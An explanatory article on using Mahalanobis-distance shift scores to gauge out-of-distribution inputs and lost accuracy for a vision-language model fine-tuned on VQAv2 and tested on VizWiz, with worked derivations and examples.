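# Mahalanobis-distance shift scores for fine-tuned vision-language models, and how well they track lost accuracy

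## What is a shift score meant to measure?

A shift score measures how far new inputs to a machine-learning model are from the data it was trained on. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the mean of the training data, with each direction rescaled by how much the training data vary along it. Computing it requires the model, its training data and the new inputs, but not the correct answers for those inputs. People who use a model on new data seldom have those answers but still want to know whether the model works.

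Suppose someone owns a vision-language model that takes images and text as input and produces text. The owner has fine-tuned it to answer questions about everyday photographs using VQAv2, a dataset with about 444,000 training questions. Blind people then start to use it, photographing a tin or a letter and asking aloud what it is. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents over 31,000 such requests. Many of the photographs are blurred, dark or badly framed, and the most common question is "What is this?" More than a quarter of the questions could not be answered from the photograph, even by a sighted person. The owner wants to know whether accuracy has fallen, but has no correct answers to check the model against.

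Researchers paid people to write answers for VizWiz, so the drop in accuracy is known. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma, a small open model from Google, on VQAv2. They measured an accuracy of 86.29% on VQAv2's validation questions and 22.92% on VizWiz. The hope is that a shift score, computed from the photographs and questions alone, would have given the owner some warning of this drop.

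### From a picture and a question to an answer

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, set out the task of visual question answering (VQA): given an image and a freely worded question about it, produce an answer in ordinary language. Their best model, now long obsolete, used one network to turn the image into a vector of 4,096 numbers and another to turn the question into a second vector. The model converted both vectors to a length of 1,024, multiplied them element by element, and passed the product to a classifier that chose among the 1,000 most frequent answers.

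A vector like this, which a model uses to represent an input internally, is called an embedding, and its numbers are the model's features. The product in the 2015 model is a joint embedding because it depends on both the image and the question. PaliGemma instead feeds the encoded image and the question into one language model, which writes the answer, but it also has embeddings. The shift score measures distance between embeddings. Measuring distance between raw pixels would work poorly because two images can be close pixel by pixel and far apart in a learned representation, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

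The owner adapts the model by fine-tuning it, which means training a pre-trained model further on data for one task. Huang and colleagues mostly fine-tuned with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

### The accuracy rule

"White", "tan" and "off-white" may all be fair answers to the same question, so Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers per question, each from a different person, and gave partial credit. If *n* of the ten people gave the model's answer, the model scores

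$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\ 1\right)$$

and accuracy on a test set is the average of this over all questions. Three matching people earn full marks, two earn two thirds, and one earns a third. Before comparing, the scoring program lowers capitals, turns number words into digits and strips articles and punctuation. After that the match must be exact.

The official score applies the rule to each of the ten possible groups of nine annotators and averages the results. This puts models on the same footing as human annotators, who can only be compared with the nine others. An answer with three matches scores 0.9, because three of the groups lose a matching person and give it two thirds, while the other seven keep all three and give it 1. One match scores 0.3, two score 0.6, and four or more score 1. In this kind of comparison, people scored 83.30% on the real photographs of the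 2015 dataset and, in Gurari and colleagues' test, 75% on VizWiz, so 100% is not a realistic ceiling.

The rule can score answers too low or too high. If six people say "yes" and four say "no", either answer earns full marks. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the early datasets, calculated that answering "yes" to every yes/no question scored 71% on those questions, where one would expect about 50%. VQAv2 was created partly to make such guessing less effective. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) describes how the dataset's makers paired almost every question with two similar images that call for different answers.

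The rule also marks good answers wrong, which is a bigger problem for anyone studying shift. A model that replies "table" where the annotators wrote "on table" gets no credit. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) had people judge the answers of models that had been moved between datasets, and accuracy rose by as much as 33.5 points over the automatic figure. On most of the test sets, the rise was larger for models trained on a different dataset, which had no chance to learn the test set's style of answer. After this correction, models still did worse on datasets they weren't trained on, but by less, so some of the apparent loss in accuracy comes from differences in how answers are worded.

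### What can change between training and use

Data drawn from the same source as the fine-tuning data are in-distribution (ID), and all other data are out-of-distribution (OOD). VizWiz differs from VQAv2 in nearly every way.

The photographs are worse than those in VQAv2, and the questions come from speech. Of these questions, 27.88% open with an uncommon first word, compared with 13.4% in VQAv2, partly because people say "Hi" or "Okay" and partly because recordings start late ("oven set to thanks?"). The combination of photograph and question can also be strange even when each is ordinary on its own. For example, a sharp photograph of a milk carton may come with a sensible question about the expiry date when the date is on the other side.

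The datasets also differ in how often each answer appears. Only 824 of the 3,000 most common answers in VizWiz are among the 3,000 most common in VQAv2. Questions with a yes or no answer make up 38% of the original VQA data and about 5% of VizWiz.

Finally, the correct answer for a given input can change. Gurari and colleagues added an instruction to the original VQA procedure, telling annotators to write "unanswerable" or "unsuitable image" where that applied. The same unclear photograph and question might therefore have a guess as the correct answer in VQA and "unanswerable" in VizWiz. In 2018, three models trained on VQAv2 scored 6% to 7% on VizWiz's unanswerable questions, and 77% to 78% after fine-tuning on VizWiz. Such questions were 34.6% of the set in that breakdown, so the gain on them accounts for roughly three quarters of the models' overall improvement, from about 14% to 47%.

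Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a way to divide a rise in error among such causes. Write P for the training data, Q for the new data, and S for a distribution over inputs that are common in both. Let R_P(x) be the model's average error on input x if right answers follow the training-time pattern, and R_Q(x) the same under the new pattern. Then

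$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

Their running example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It was trained on data from West Virginia, and its accuracy falls from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. Accuracy may fall because Maryland has more of the people whose employment was already hard to predict in West Virginia (the first bracket), because people with the same characteristics are more or less likely to have a job in Maryland (the middle term), or because Maryland has kinds of people who barely appear in the training data (the last bracket).

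A shift score measures distance from the training data, so it is most useful for identifying inputs of a kind that was rare in training. Difficult inputs may still be close to the training data if they are of a familiar kind. If the correct answers change but the images and questions don't, the score stays the same no matter how many of the model's answers are now wrong.

Researchers also grade OOD data by how much they differ from the training data. Huang and colleagues use a definition from work on OOD detection, in which near OOD data look like the training data but differ in meaning, and far OOD data differ in both appearance and meaning. They apply it loosely, since one of their near sets consists of VQAv2 questions reworded to keep the same meaning. In practice, the groups differ by origin. The six near sets differ from VQAv2 in some respect, while the three far sets, which include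 VizWiz, take both their images and their text from elsewhere.

### Three jobs for one score

A model's owner might want a shift score to detect unfamiliar inputs, rank whole test sets by the model's accuracy on them, or predict which individual answers are wrong. Each task needs its own measure of success, and a score that succeeds at one may fail at the others.

Researchers brought the Mahalanobis distance into deep learning to detect unfamiliar inputs, a task called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Salehi and colleagues list a 2018 version among the standard scores for this task. Performance is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. If two familiar photographs score 10 and 14 and two unfamiliar ones score 12 and 20, the unfamiliar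 photograph scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. The AUROC doesn't take into account whether the model answered correctly, so a detector can have a perfect AUROC even if the model is accurate on unfamiliar photographs.

To judge how well a shift score ranks test sets, one averages the score over each set and computes the Pearson correlation between these averages and the accuracies. Three sets with average scores of 10, 20 and 30 and accuracies of 80%, 70% and 30% give a correlation of −0.94, where −1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a falling line. Huang and colleagues report correlations of −0.63, −0.74 and −0.78 for distances in question, image and joint embeddings. A correlation does not measure how much accuracy is lost. Accuracies of 80%, 79% and 75% would also give −0.94, but the model's owner could have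 ignored so small a drop. Estimating the accuracy itself without correct answers is a further step, known as label-free accuracy estimation.

Failure prediction means predicting which individual answers are wrong. AUROC can measure this too, as the chance that a wrong answer has a higher shift score than a right one. If the wrong answers have shift scores of 15 and 30 and the right ones 10 and 20, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The VQA rule can give an answer partial credit, such as 0.3 or 0.6, so evaluators must first decide whether such answers count as right.

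Risk-coverage curves do not require that decision. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) let a model decline to answer. They define coverage as the share of questions it answers and risk as its average error on those. A model that answers the four least distant of ten questions and gets one of the four wrong has a coverage of 40% and a risk of 25%. Moving the cut-off traces the curve. Models with over 70% accuracy on VQAv2 that used their own output probabilities to decide when to answer could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions while keeping the risk at 1%. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) reports that a cut-off that yields a given risk on familiar data does not yield the same risk on OOD data.

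A shift score that ranks test sets by accuracy can appear to predict errors on individual questions even when it doesn't. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in one set and 50 of 100 in another, and the shift score is 10 for every question in the easier set and 20 for every question in the harder set. Within either set, the score does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Pooling the 200 questions still gives an AUROC of 0.74 for errors (counting ties as half), only because the scores differ between the two sets.

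### Low accuracy and lost accuracy

Test-time degradation is the accuracy a model loses because the test data differ from its training data. For VizWiz, a fairer measure of this loss is the gap between the model's 22.92% and the accuracy of the same model fine-tuned on VizWiz. The 63-point gap from its 86.29% on VQAv2 may partly reflect VizWiz being harder. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *PaliGemma*, fine-tuned the model on each of many datasets, starting from the same pre-trained model and image resolution as Huang and colleagues. The table compares the two groups' results on the three far OOD sets. OK-VQA questions require outside knowledge, and TextVQA questions require reading text in the image.

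| Test set | Accuracy after tuning on VQAv2 (Huang and colleagues) | Accuracy after tuning on the set's own training data (Beyer and colleagues) | Points below VQAv2's 86.29 | Points below own tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | 22.92 | 73.7 | 63.4 | 50.8 |
| OK-VQA | 48.30 | 63.5 | 38.0 | 15.2 |
| TextVQA | 42.08 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 13.4 |

On VizWiz, most of the gap looks like real degradation. On TextVQA, less than a third of it does, and the rest is present even for a model trained on that task. The comparison is rough because Beyer and colleagues trained all of the model's weights rather than using LoRA, and the test questions sometimes differ. Their model scored 83.2 on VQAv2 itself, so differences of about three points mean little.

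Agrawal and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in 2022, using a single code base and the same test questions throughout. After fine-tuning on VQAv2, ALBEF, an older vision-language model, scored 72.09% on VQAv2 and 19.81% on VizWiz. When fine-tuned on VizWiz, it still reached only 47.14% on VizWiz. About 27 of the 52 points between the first two scores were therefore lost accuracy.

Degradation is the gap between a model's accuracy on new data and the accuracy it could reach there with suitable training. It does not mean that fine-tuning did harm, because a model can improve on a dataset and still fall well short of what it could reach. PaliGemma scored 16.84% on VizWiz before Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on VQAv2, and the fine-tuning raised that score by six points.

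Huang and colleagues correlate the shift score with plain accuracy, which mixes difficulty and degradation. Using the shortfall instead can change the order of the test sets. TextVQA has lower accuracy than OK-VQA but a slightly smaller shortfall in the table. The order by shortfall also depends on which TextVQA questions are used. *PaliGemma 2* (2024) lists 59.0 rather than 55.5 for the original PaliGemma on the validation questions, which would raise TextVQA's shortfall to about 17 points, more than OK-VQA's.

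## How is Mahalanobis distance computed from a model's features?

The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced his distance in 1936, after working on how to compare skulls by their measurements. A difference of five millimetres may be ordinary for the length of a skull but unusual for the width of an eye socket, and some measurements are correlated. The features of a neural network pose the same problem, because they vary by different amounts and many are correlated.

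Write *z* for an embedding with *d* features and μ for the mean of the training embeddings. Let Σ be their covariance matrix, a *d* × *d* table with the variance of each feature on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

If two features have mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 0.25), their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in Euclidean distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4 because they lie one and four standard deviations from the mean.

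The off-diagonal entries account for correlation. If two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, the point (1, 1) has a distance of 1.05, while (1, −1) has a distance of 3.16 because the features usually rise and fall together. SAS's *what is mahalanobis distance* (2012), a tutorial from a maker of statistical software, describes the calculation geometrically as transforming the data so that the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, then measuring ordinary distance.

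The same quantity is also a sum over *d* perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of Σ:

$$D^2(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{l_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here *l*ᵢ is how far *z* lies from the mean along direction *i*, and λᵢ is the variance of the training data along that direction. Directions with little variance get a large weight. For example, where the variance is 0.01, a displacement of 1 adds 100 to the squared distance.

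### One Gaussian per class

The version of Mahalanobis distance that became standard in OOD detection comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018). The method starts with a trained image classifier whose last step uses a softmax to turn features into class probabilities. It takes the features that enter this step and fits a class-conditional Gaussian to them, meaning one normal distribution for each class.

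To do so, they compute the mean of each class and a single covariance matrix for all classes:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\hat\mu_c)(z_i-\hat\mu_c)^\top$$

*N*_c is the number of training images in class *c*, *N* is the total number of training images, and *y*ᵢ is the class of image *i*. Each image contributes its deviation from its own class mean, so the shared covariance matrix is the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size.

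*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives a shortage of data as one reason for sharing a covariance matrix across classes. CIFAR-100, one of the datasets in the 2018 experiments, has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes, or 500 per class. The network had 512 final features, but a covariance matrix estimated from 500 points has a rank of at most 499, so a separate matrix for each class would have no inverse.

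The score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class mean, with a minus sign so that familiar inputs score higher:

$$M(x) = -\min_c\,(z-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_c)$$

A shift score drops the minus sign.

Lee and colleagues then add two refinements. They change every pixel of the input by a small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the score, and compute the score again on the altered image:

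$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x M(x)\big)$$

The change helps if it raises the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. The value of ε was chosen from eleven candidates between 0 and 0.2.

They also compute a score at several layers of the network, each with its own class means and covariance, and take a weighted sum of the scores. A logistic regression sets the weights by learning to separate familiar from unfamiliar images in a validation set, and layers that don't help separate them get weights near zero.

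### Why Gaussian classes lead to a softmax

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by a link to the softmax. Suppose the features of class *c* follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and covariance Σ, and a share π_c of all inputs belongs to that class. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class *c* given the features is

$$P(c\mid z) = \frac{\pi_c \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\big)}{\sum_k \pi_k \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)\big)}$$

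The constant in front of each normal density depends only on Σ, so it has already cancelled. Multiplying out the exponent for class *c* gives

$$-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;-\; \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The leading term is the same for every class, so it cancels too. What remains is linear in *z*:

$$P(c\mid z)=\frac{\exp(w_c^\top z+b_c)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k^\top z+b_k)},\qquad w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\quad b_c=\log\pi_c-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

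This is a softmax classifier with weights *w*_c and biases *b*_c. If each class had its own covariance, the quadratic term would not cancel and the result would no longer be linear in the features.

Because this term cancels, a classifier can be almost certain about an input that lies far from all its training data, and the distance can add information that the classifier's probabilities lack. If two equally common classes have means (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and unit covariance, the softmax gives the right-hand class the same probability, above 99.9999%, at its mean (3, 0) and at (3, 10). The distance to the nearest class mean is 0 at the first point and 10 at the second.

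Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a softmax, but the reverse isn't true, so a softmax classifier doesn't justify assuming that the features are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues write only that the features "might" follow such distributions, and offer some evidence. When they discarded the softmax and assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean, the CIFAR-100 accuracy of a ResNet (a common type of image network) fell only from 78.08% to 77.86%, while DenseNet's fell from 77.64% to 74.01%. Class means and one covariance matrix evidently contain most of the information the classifier needs, but this doesn't show that the classes are Gaussian, because non-Gaussian classes can also be easy to separate.

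Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested the assumption on larger models. They sampled features from the fitted Gaussians and compared their lengths with those of real features. In SwinV2-B, a strong image classifier, the real features varied far more in length than the sampled ones, both within and between classes. Its class variances also deviated from the shared covariance by 0.26 on their measure, compared with 0.05 for a vision transformer (ViT) whose features were close to Gaussian.

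Detection was better for the model with the better fit. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the detector wrongly accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar images for SwinV2-B and 31.3% for the ViT, although SwinV2-B classified images more accurately. To address this, Müller and Hein scale every feature vector to the same length before fitting.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, argue that the distance works for a different reason. They took a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and sorted the directions of its 512-dimensional feature space by variance. A simple classifier reached 94.1% accuracy using only the nine directions with the most variance, the same as with all 512, but only 20.5% using the other 503.

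Unlike classification, detection worked better with the other 503 directions than with the nine high-variance ones. The AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers was 0.94 with the 503, as good as with all 512, and 0.88 with the nine. If a score gets most of its signal from directions that hardly matter for classification, there is little reason to expect it to track the classifier's mistakes.

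The number of directions needed for good detection varies across models and datasets. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, used a network trained on CIFAR-100 to detect images from CIFAR-10, which look similar but show different classes. Only the 120 directions with the most variance separated the two datasets. The rest added about the same amount to the distances for both, which obscured the difference and left an AUROC of 0.75. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared many pre-trained vision models and found that some need only a few directions for good detection, while others need almost all of them. A good result with one model's features is therefore weak evidence about how well the method works with another's.

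### What the 2018 detector achieved

The table gives Lee and colleagues' results for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. ODIN, the leading detector at the time, rescales the softmax outputs and perturbs the input.

| Score | AUROC | House numbers caught when 95% of familiar images pass |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.8988 | 32.47% |
| ODIN | 0.9665 | 86.55% |
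| Mahalanobis, final features only | 0.9392 | 54.51% |
| Mahalanobis with input perturbation | 0.9830 | 92.26% |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 0.9837 | 91.45% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 0.9914 | 96.42% |

The plain distance beat the softmax probability but lost to ODIN. With the refinements, the method beat ODIN on all 18 combinations of network, training set and unfamiliar set. The largest gains were on CIFAR-100, where the share of unfamiliar scene photographs detected with a ResNet rose from 45.6% using ODIN to 90.9% using the full method.

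These figures depend on data that a model's owner would rarely have. Lee and colleagues tuned ε and the layer weights on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar source they wanted to detect. They also repeated the tuning with the unfamiliar images replaced by familiar ones altered to fool the classifier. The method still had the highest AUROC in all 18 combinations, but some results fell steeply. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share of house numbers detected dropped from 91.9% to 41.9%.

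Later researchers kept the class means and the shared covariance but mostly dropped the perturbation and the combination of layers. According to Müller and Hein, the field now uses only the features just before the classifier's last step. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) and *MahaVar* (2026) omit both the perturbation and the combination of layers from their definitions. Researchers have also applied the Gaussian model to vision-language models. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fits Gaussian classes with a shared covariance to the embeddings of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text.

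### One Gaussian for all the data

CLIP can sort images into a list of named classes, but a model that writes free-form answers has no such list. One can instead ignore classes and fit a single normal distribution to all the training features. This gives the single-Gaussian score, which Kamoi and Kobayashi call the marginal Mahalanobis distance:

$$D_0^2(z)=(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0),\qquad \Sigma_0=\frac1N\sum_i (z_i-\mu_0)(z_i-\mu_0)^\top$$

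Here μ₀ is the mean of all training features. Huang and colleagues use the square root of this quantity for PaliGemma, as does their companion paper, *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025). Ren and colleagues use the single Gaussian as a baseline. They subtract its squared distance from the class-conditional squared distance to get a "relative" distance.

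The pooled covariance Σ₀ contains the spread within classes plus the spread of the class means around the overall mean:

$$\Sigma_0=\Sigma+\sum_c \pi_c(\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^\top$$

In the earlier example, two equally common classes have means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and unit covariance. The overall mean is (0, 0). Each class mean is 3 units from it along the first feature, which adds 9 to that feature's variance, so the covariance of the pooled data is diag(10, 1). As a result, some points are unusual under one score but not the other.

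| Point | Distance to nearest class mean | Distance to pooled mean |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), the mean of a class | 0 | 0.95 |
| (0, 0), midway between the classes | 3 | 0 |
| (9, 0), beyond one class | 6 | 2.85 |
| (3, 3), off to the side of one class | 3 | 3.15 |

The point (0, 0) is three standard deviations from either class, in a region with hardly any training data, yet it gets the lowest possible single-Gaussian score, below that of a typical class member. The single Gaussian also understates how unusual (9, 0) is, because the gap between the classes inflates the variance in that direction. The two scores are nearly equal for a point like (3, 3), which deviates in a direction unrelated to the classes.

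With many features and few classes, most directions are of this last kind. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's comparison on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, both scores had an AUROC of 0.9392. This is unsurprising because ten class means can differ from the overall mean in at most nine independent directions. Once the 512 features are rescaled so that the shared covariance is the identity matrix, the two scores treat the other 503 directions identically.

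That is less reassuring when there are more clusters, because their means can occupy more directions. The training data for visual question answering may well form many clusters, by kind of question or kind of scene. An input that falls between them could get a low single-Gaussian score even though the training data contains nothing like it.

### What the average score of a dataset measures

Two identities for squared distances show what contributes to a test set's average score. Both use the trace of a matrix, written tr, which is the sum of its diagonal entries.

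For the training data themselves, the average squared distance is always *d*, the number of features:

$$\frac1N\sum_i (z_i-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z_i-\mu)=\mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma^{-1}\,\frac1N\sum_i (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top\Big)=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma)=d$$

The derivation requires only that Σ has full rank, is not regularised, and is computed by dividing by *N*. (Dividing by *N* − 1 makes the average squared distance *d*(*N* − 1)/*N* instead.) The data need not be Gaussian. For example, a single feature with the values 0, 0, 0 and 10 has mean 2.5 and variance 18.75, so the squared distances are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 3, and their average is exactly 1.

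The training average is *d* for any data, so it doesn't show that the Gaussian fits well. For the class-conditional score, by the same argument, the squared distance to an image's own class mean also averages *d*. The squared distance to the nearest class mean is never larger, so its average is at most *d*.

Huang and colleagues take the square root of each squared distance before averaging, which lowers the result. In the example, three of the distances are 0.58 and one is 1.73, so the average is 0.87. In general, the average unsquared distance of the training data is at most √*d*, and it equals √*d* only if every point is equally far from the mean.

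For a test set with mean μ_test and covariance Σ_test, write *z* − μ as (*z* − μ_test) + (μ_test − μ) and expand. The cross terms average to zero, which leaves

$$\overline{D^2}=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_{\text{test}})+(\mu_{\text{test}}-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{test}}-\mu)$$

The trace measures how spread out the test set is relative to the training data. The other term is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the test and training means. Either term can make the average high, and a narrow test set can have a lower average than the training data even if its mean has moved away from the training mean.

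For example, suppose the training data have mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 0.25), as at the start, so their average squared distance is 2. If a test set has mean (1, 0) and half the training standard deviation in each feature, its trace term is 0.25 + 0.25 and its mean term is 0.25. Its average squared distance is 0.75, well below 2, even though its mean has shifted by half a training standard deviation in the first feature. If another test set has mean (0, 0) and twice the training standard deviation in only the second feature, its average squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5.

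A test set with one kind of question about one kind of scene could be narrow enough to get a low shift score, even if the model answers the questions badly.

Taking the square root of the squared distance can also change how test sets rank, even though it doesn't change the order of individual inputs. This is because squared distances give more weight to a few extreme inputs. Suppose one set contains two inputs at distances 1 and 8, and another contains two inputs at distance 5. The second set has the larger average distance (5 against 4.5), but the first has the larger average squared distance (32.5 against 25).

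Typical distances also grow with the number of dimensions, *d*. If the features are Gaussian and *d* is 1,000, squared distances have a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 45, so nearly all unsquared distances lie within about 2 units of 31.6. An input at the feature mean would be extremely unusual, but its score of zero would rank it as the most familiar input possible.

Something similar happens with real models. Müller and Hein point out that plain black or single-coloured images often produce short feature vectors. In models where shorter vectors tend to have smaller Mahalanobis distances, the detector tends to classify such images as familiar.

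### Choosing a layer, pooling tokens and inverting the covariance

The formula takes one feature vector per input, which can come from different layers of the network. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, features from earlier layers often detected unfamiliar images better than those from the final layer. The last layers hold mostly what the network needs for its output, with less detail about the particular input. The best layer for detecting unfamiliar images may not be the best for predicting wrong answers.

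Each layer also produces more than one vector. An image network has a set of features at every position in the image, and Lee and colleagues average these across positions. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a vector for every token (a small piece of text or image). Huang and colleagues average the token vectors from the final layer.

Averaging token features can dilute local changes. If one token in a hundred moves by 10 units and the others don't move, the average moves by 0.1. Whether 0.1 counts as a large shift depends on how much such averages vary across the training data. An unreadable expiry date on an otherwise ordinary milk carton might hardly change the average, even when the question is about that date.

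Estimating the covariance matrix requires enough data, since with 1,000 features it has 500,500 separate entries. According to *High dimensionality* (2019), twentieth-century statisticians developed their methods for data with far fewer variables than observations, a condition that deep features can easily violate.

In an extreme case, someone on a mailing list for the statistical language R had computed distances for four random points in three dimensions. Liaw (2004), in *Mahalanobis*, replied that with one more point than there are dimensions, every point is equally far from the mean. The estimated covariance fits the sample so closely that the distances carry no information about the sample.

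Milder shortages make new data look further away than they are. For Gaussian features, the expected squared distance of a fresh input from the same source as the training data is

$$\frac{d\,(N+1)}{N-d-2}$$

With 1,000 features and 2,000 training inputs, new inputs from the same distribution have an average score of about 2,005, twice the training average of 1,000. With 10,000 training inputs their average is about 1,111, and with 444,000, the size of VQAv2's training set, it is about 1,002. The effective sample is smaller for image embeddings, because several VQAv2 questions share each photograph. The fairest reference point for a test set is the average score of held-out data from the training source, because that average includes the same inflation.

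More data don't help if some features are exact linear combinations of others. The covariance matrix then has zero variance in some directions, so it can't be inverted. *Igeood* (2022) reports that this happens often with deep features and uses the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero variances and ignores the remaining directions. The alternative is to regularise, for instance by adding a small constant to the variance in every direction.

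The choice matters most for inputs that differ from the training mean along a direction in which the training data did not vary. Suppose the variances along three directions are 4, 0.25 and 0, and a new input lies 1 unit from the mean along the third. This displacement adds nothing to the squared distance with the pseudo-inverse, 100 with ε = 0.01, and 10,000 with ε = 0.0001.

Both repairs also change the average squared distance over the training data. With the pseudo-inverse, it equals the rank of the covariance, which is 2 here instead of 3. With regularisation, it is the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + ε) over all directions, or about 1.96 for ε = 0.01. A published average below *d* may therefore reflect how the researchers inverted the matrix, so comparing scores across studies requires knowing which method each used.

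## How is the score computed for a fine-tuned vision-language model?

Huang and colleagues fine-tune PaliGemma on VQAv2, turn every training example into an embedding, and fit one mean and one covariance matrix to those embeddings. They then compute each test input's Mahalanobis distance from the mean, and a test set's score is the average of these distances. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, which is mainly about a fine-tuning method called DiGraP, uses the same procedure. Both papers base it on *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection in Visual Question Answering* (Shi and Lee, 2024), which used such distances to detect unfamiliar image-question pairs with older models.

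### Fine-tuning PaliGemma

PaliGemma's image encoder cuts a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into 14 × 14 pixel squares, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 image tokens. The language model receives these tokens, followed by the tokens of the question.

Huang and colleagues trained the model on VQAv2's 443,752 training questions for ten epochs (complete passes through the data). They applied LoRA only to the attention weights, the four matrices in each layer through which tokens exchange information. For a fixed matrix *W*, LoRA learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

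$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* is 2,048 × 2,048, the rank of 8 that they chose makes *B* 2,048 × 8 and *A* 8 × 2,048. Training adjusts the 32,768 numbers in *B* and *A* and leaves the 4.2 million in *W* unchanged. The corrections in PaliGemma's language model add up to about 1.8 million numbers, in a model with nearly 3 billion, based on the layer sizes that Ji (2024) lists in *Gemma explained*, a post on Google's developer blog.

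The researchers kept the model version with the highest accuracy on VQAv2's validation questions, so its 86.29% accuracy on those questions is slightly inflated. The Gaussian fit, however, uses only the training set.

The score measures an input's distance from VQAv2, not from all of PaliGemma's training data. An input can therefore be far from VQAv2 but similar to what the model saw in pre-training. For example, questions about the label on a tin may be rare in VQAv2, but *PaliGemma* lists transcribing all the text in an image among the pre-training tasks. Measuring distance from all the training data is impossible for most mainstream vision-language models because, as *OODBench* (2026) points out, developers release either nothing or only the model's parameters. Some of PaliGemma's pre-training datasets are also private.

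### Three embeddings from one model

The researchers extract an embedding for the image alone, one for the question alone and a joint embedding for both. All three come from the language model's final layer, just before the head that converts features into word probabilities.

In PaliGemma, image and question tokens can attend to each other, so by the final layer the vectors at the image positions also depend on the question. To get an embedding of the image alone, Huang and colleagues mask out the question tokens and average the vectors at the image positions. For the question embedding, they mask out the image tokens and use the vectors at the question positions.

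For the joint embedding they feed in both, average each part separately, and then take the mean of the two averages. With *N* image tokens and *M* question tokens, whose final vectors are *h*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ, this gives

$$f(v,q)=\frac12\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}g_j\right)$$

The order of averaging matters because an image has 256 tokens and a question may have only eight. In a plain average over all 264 tokens, the question would get 3% of the weight. The joint score gives it half, so each question token counts 32 times as much as an image token. Some of the joint score's sensitivity to the question therefore comes from the formula itself.

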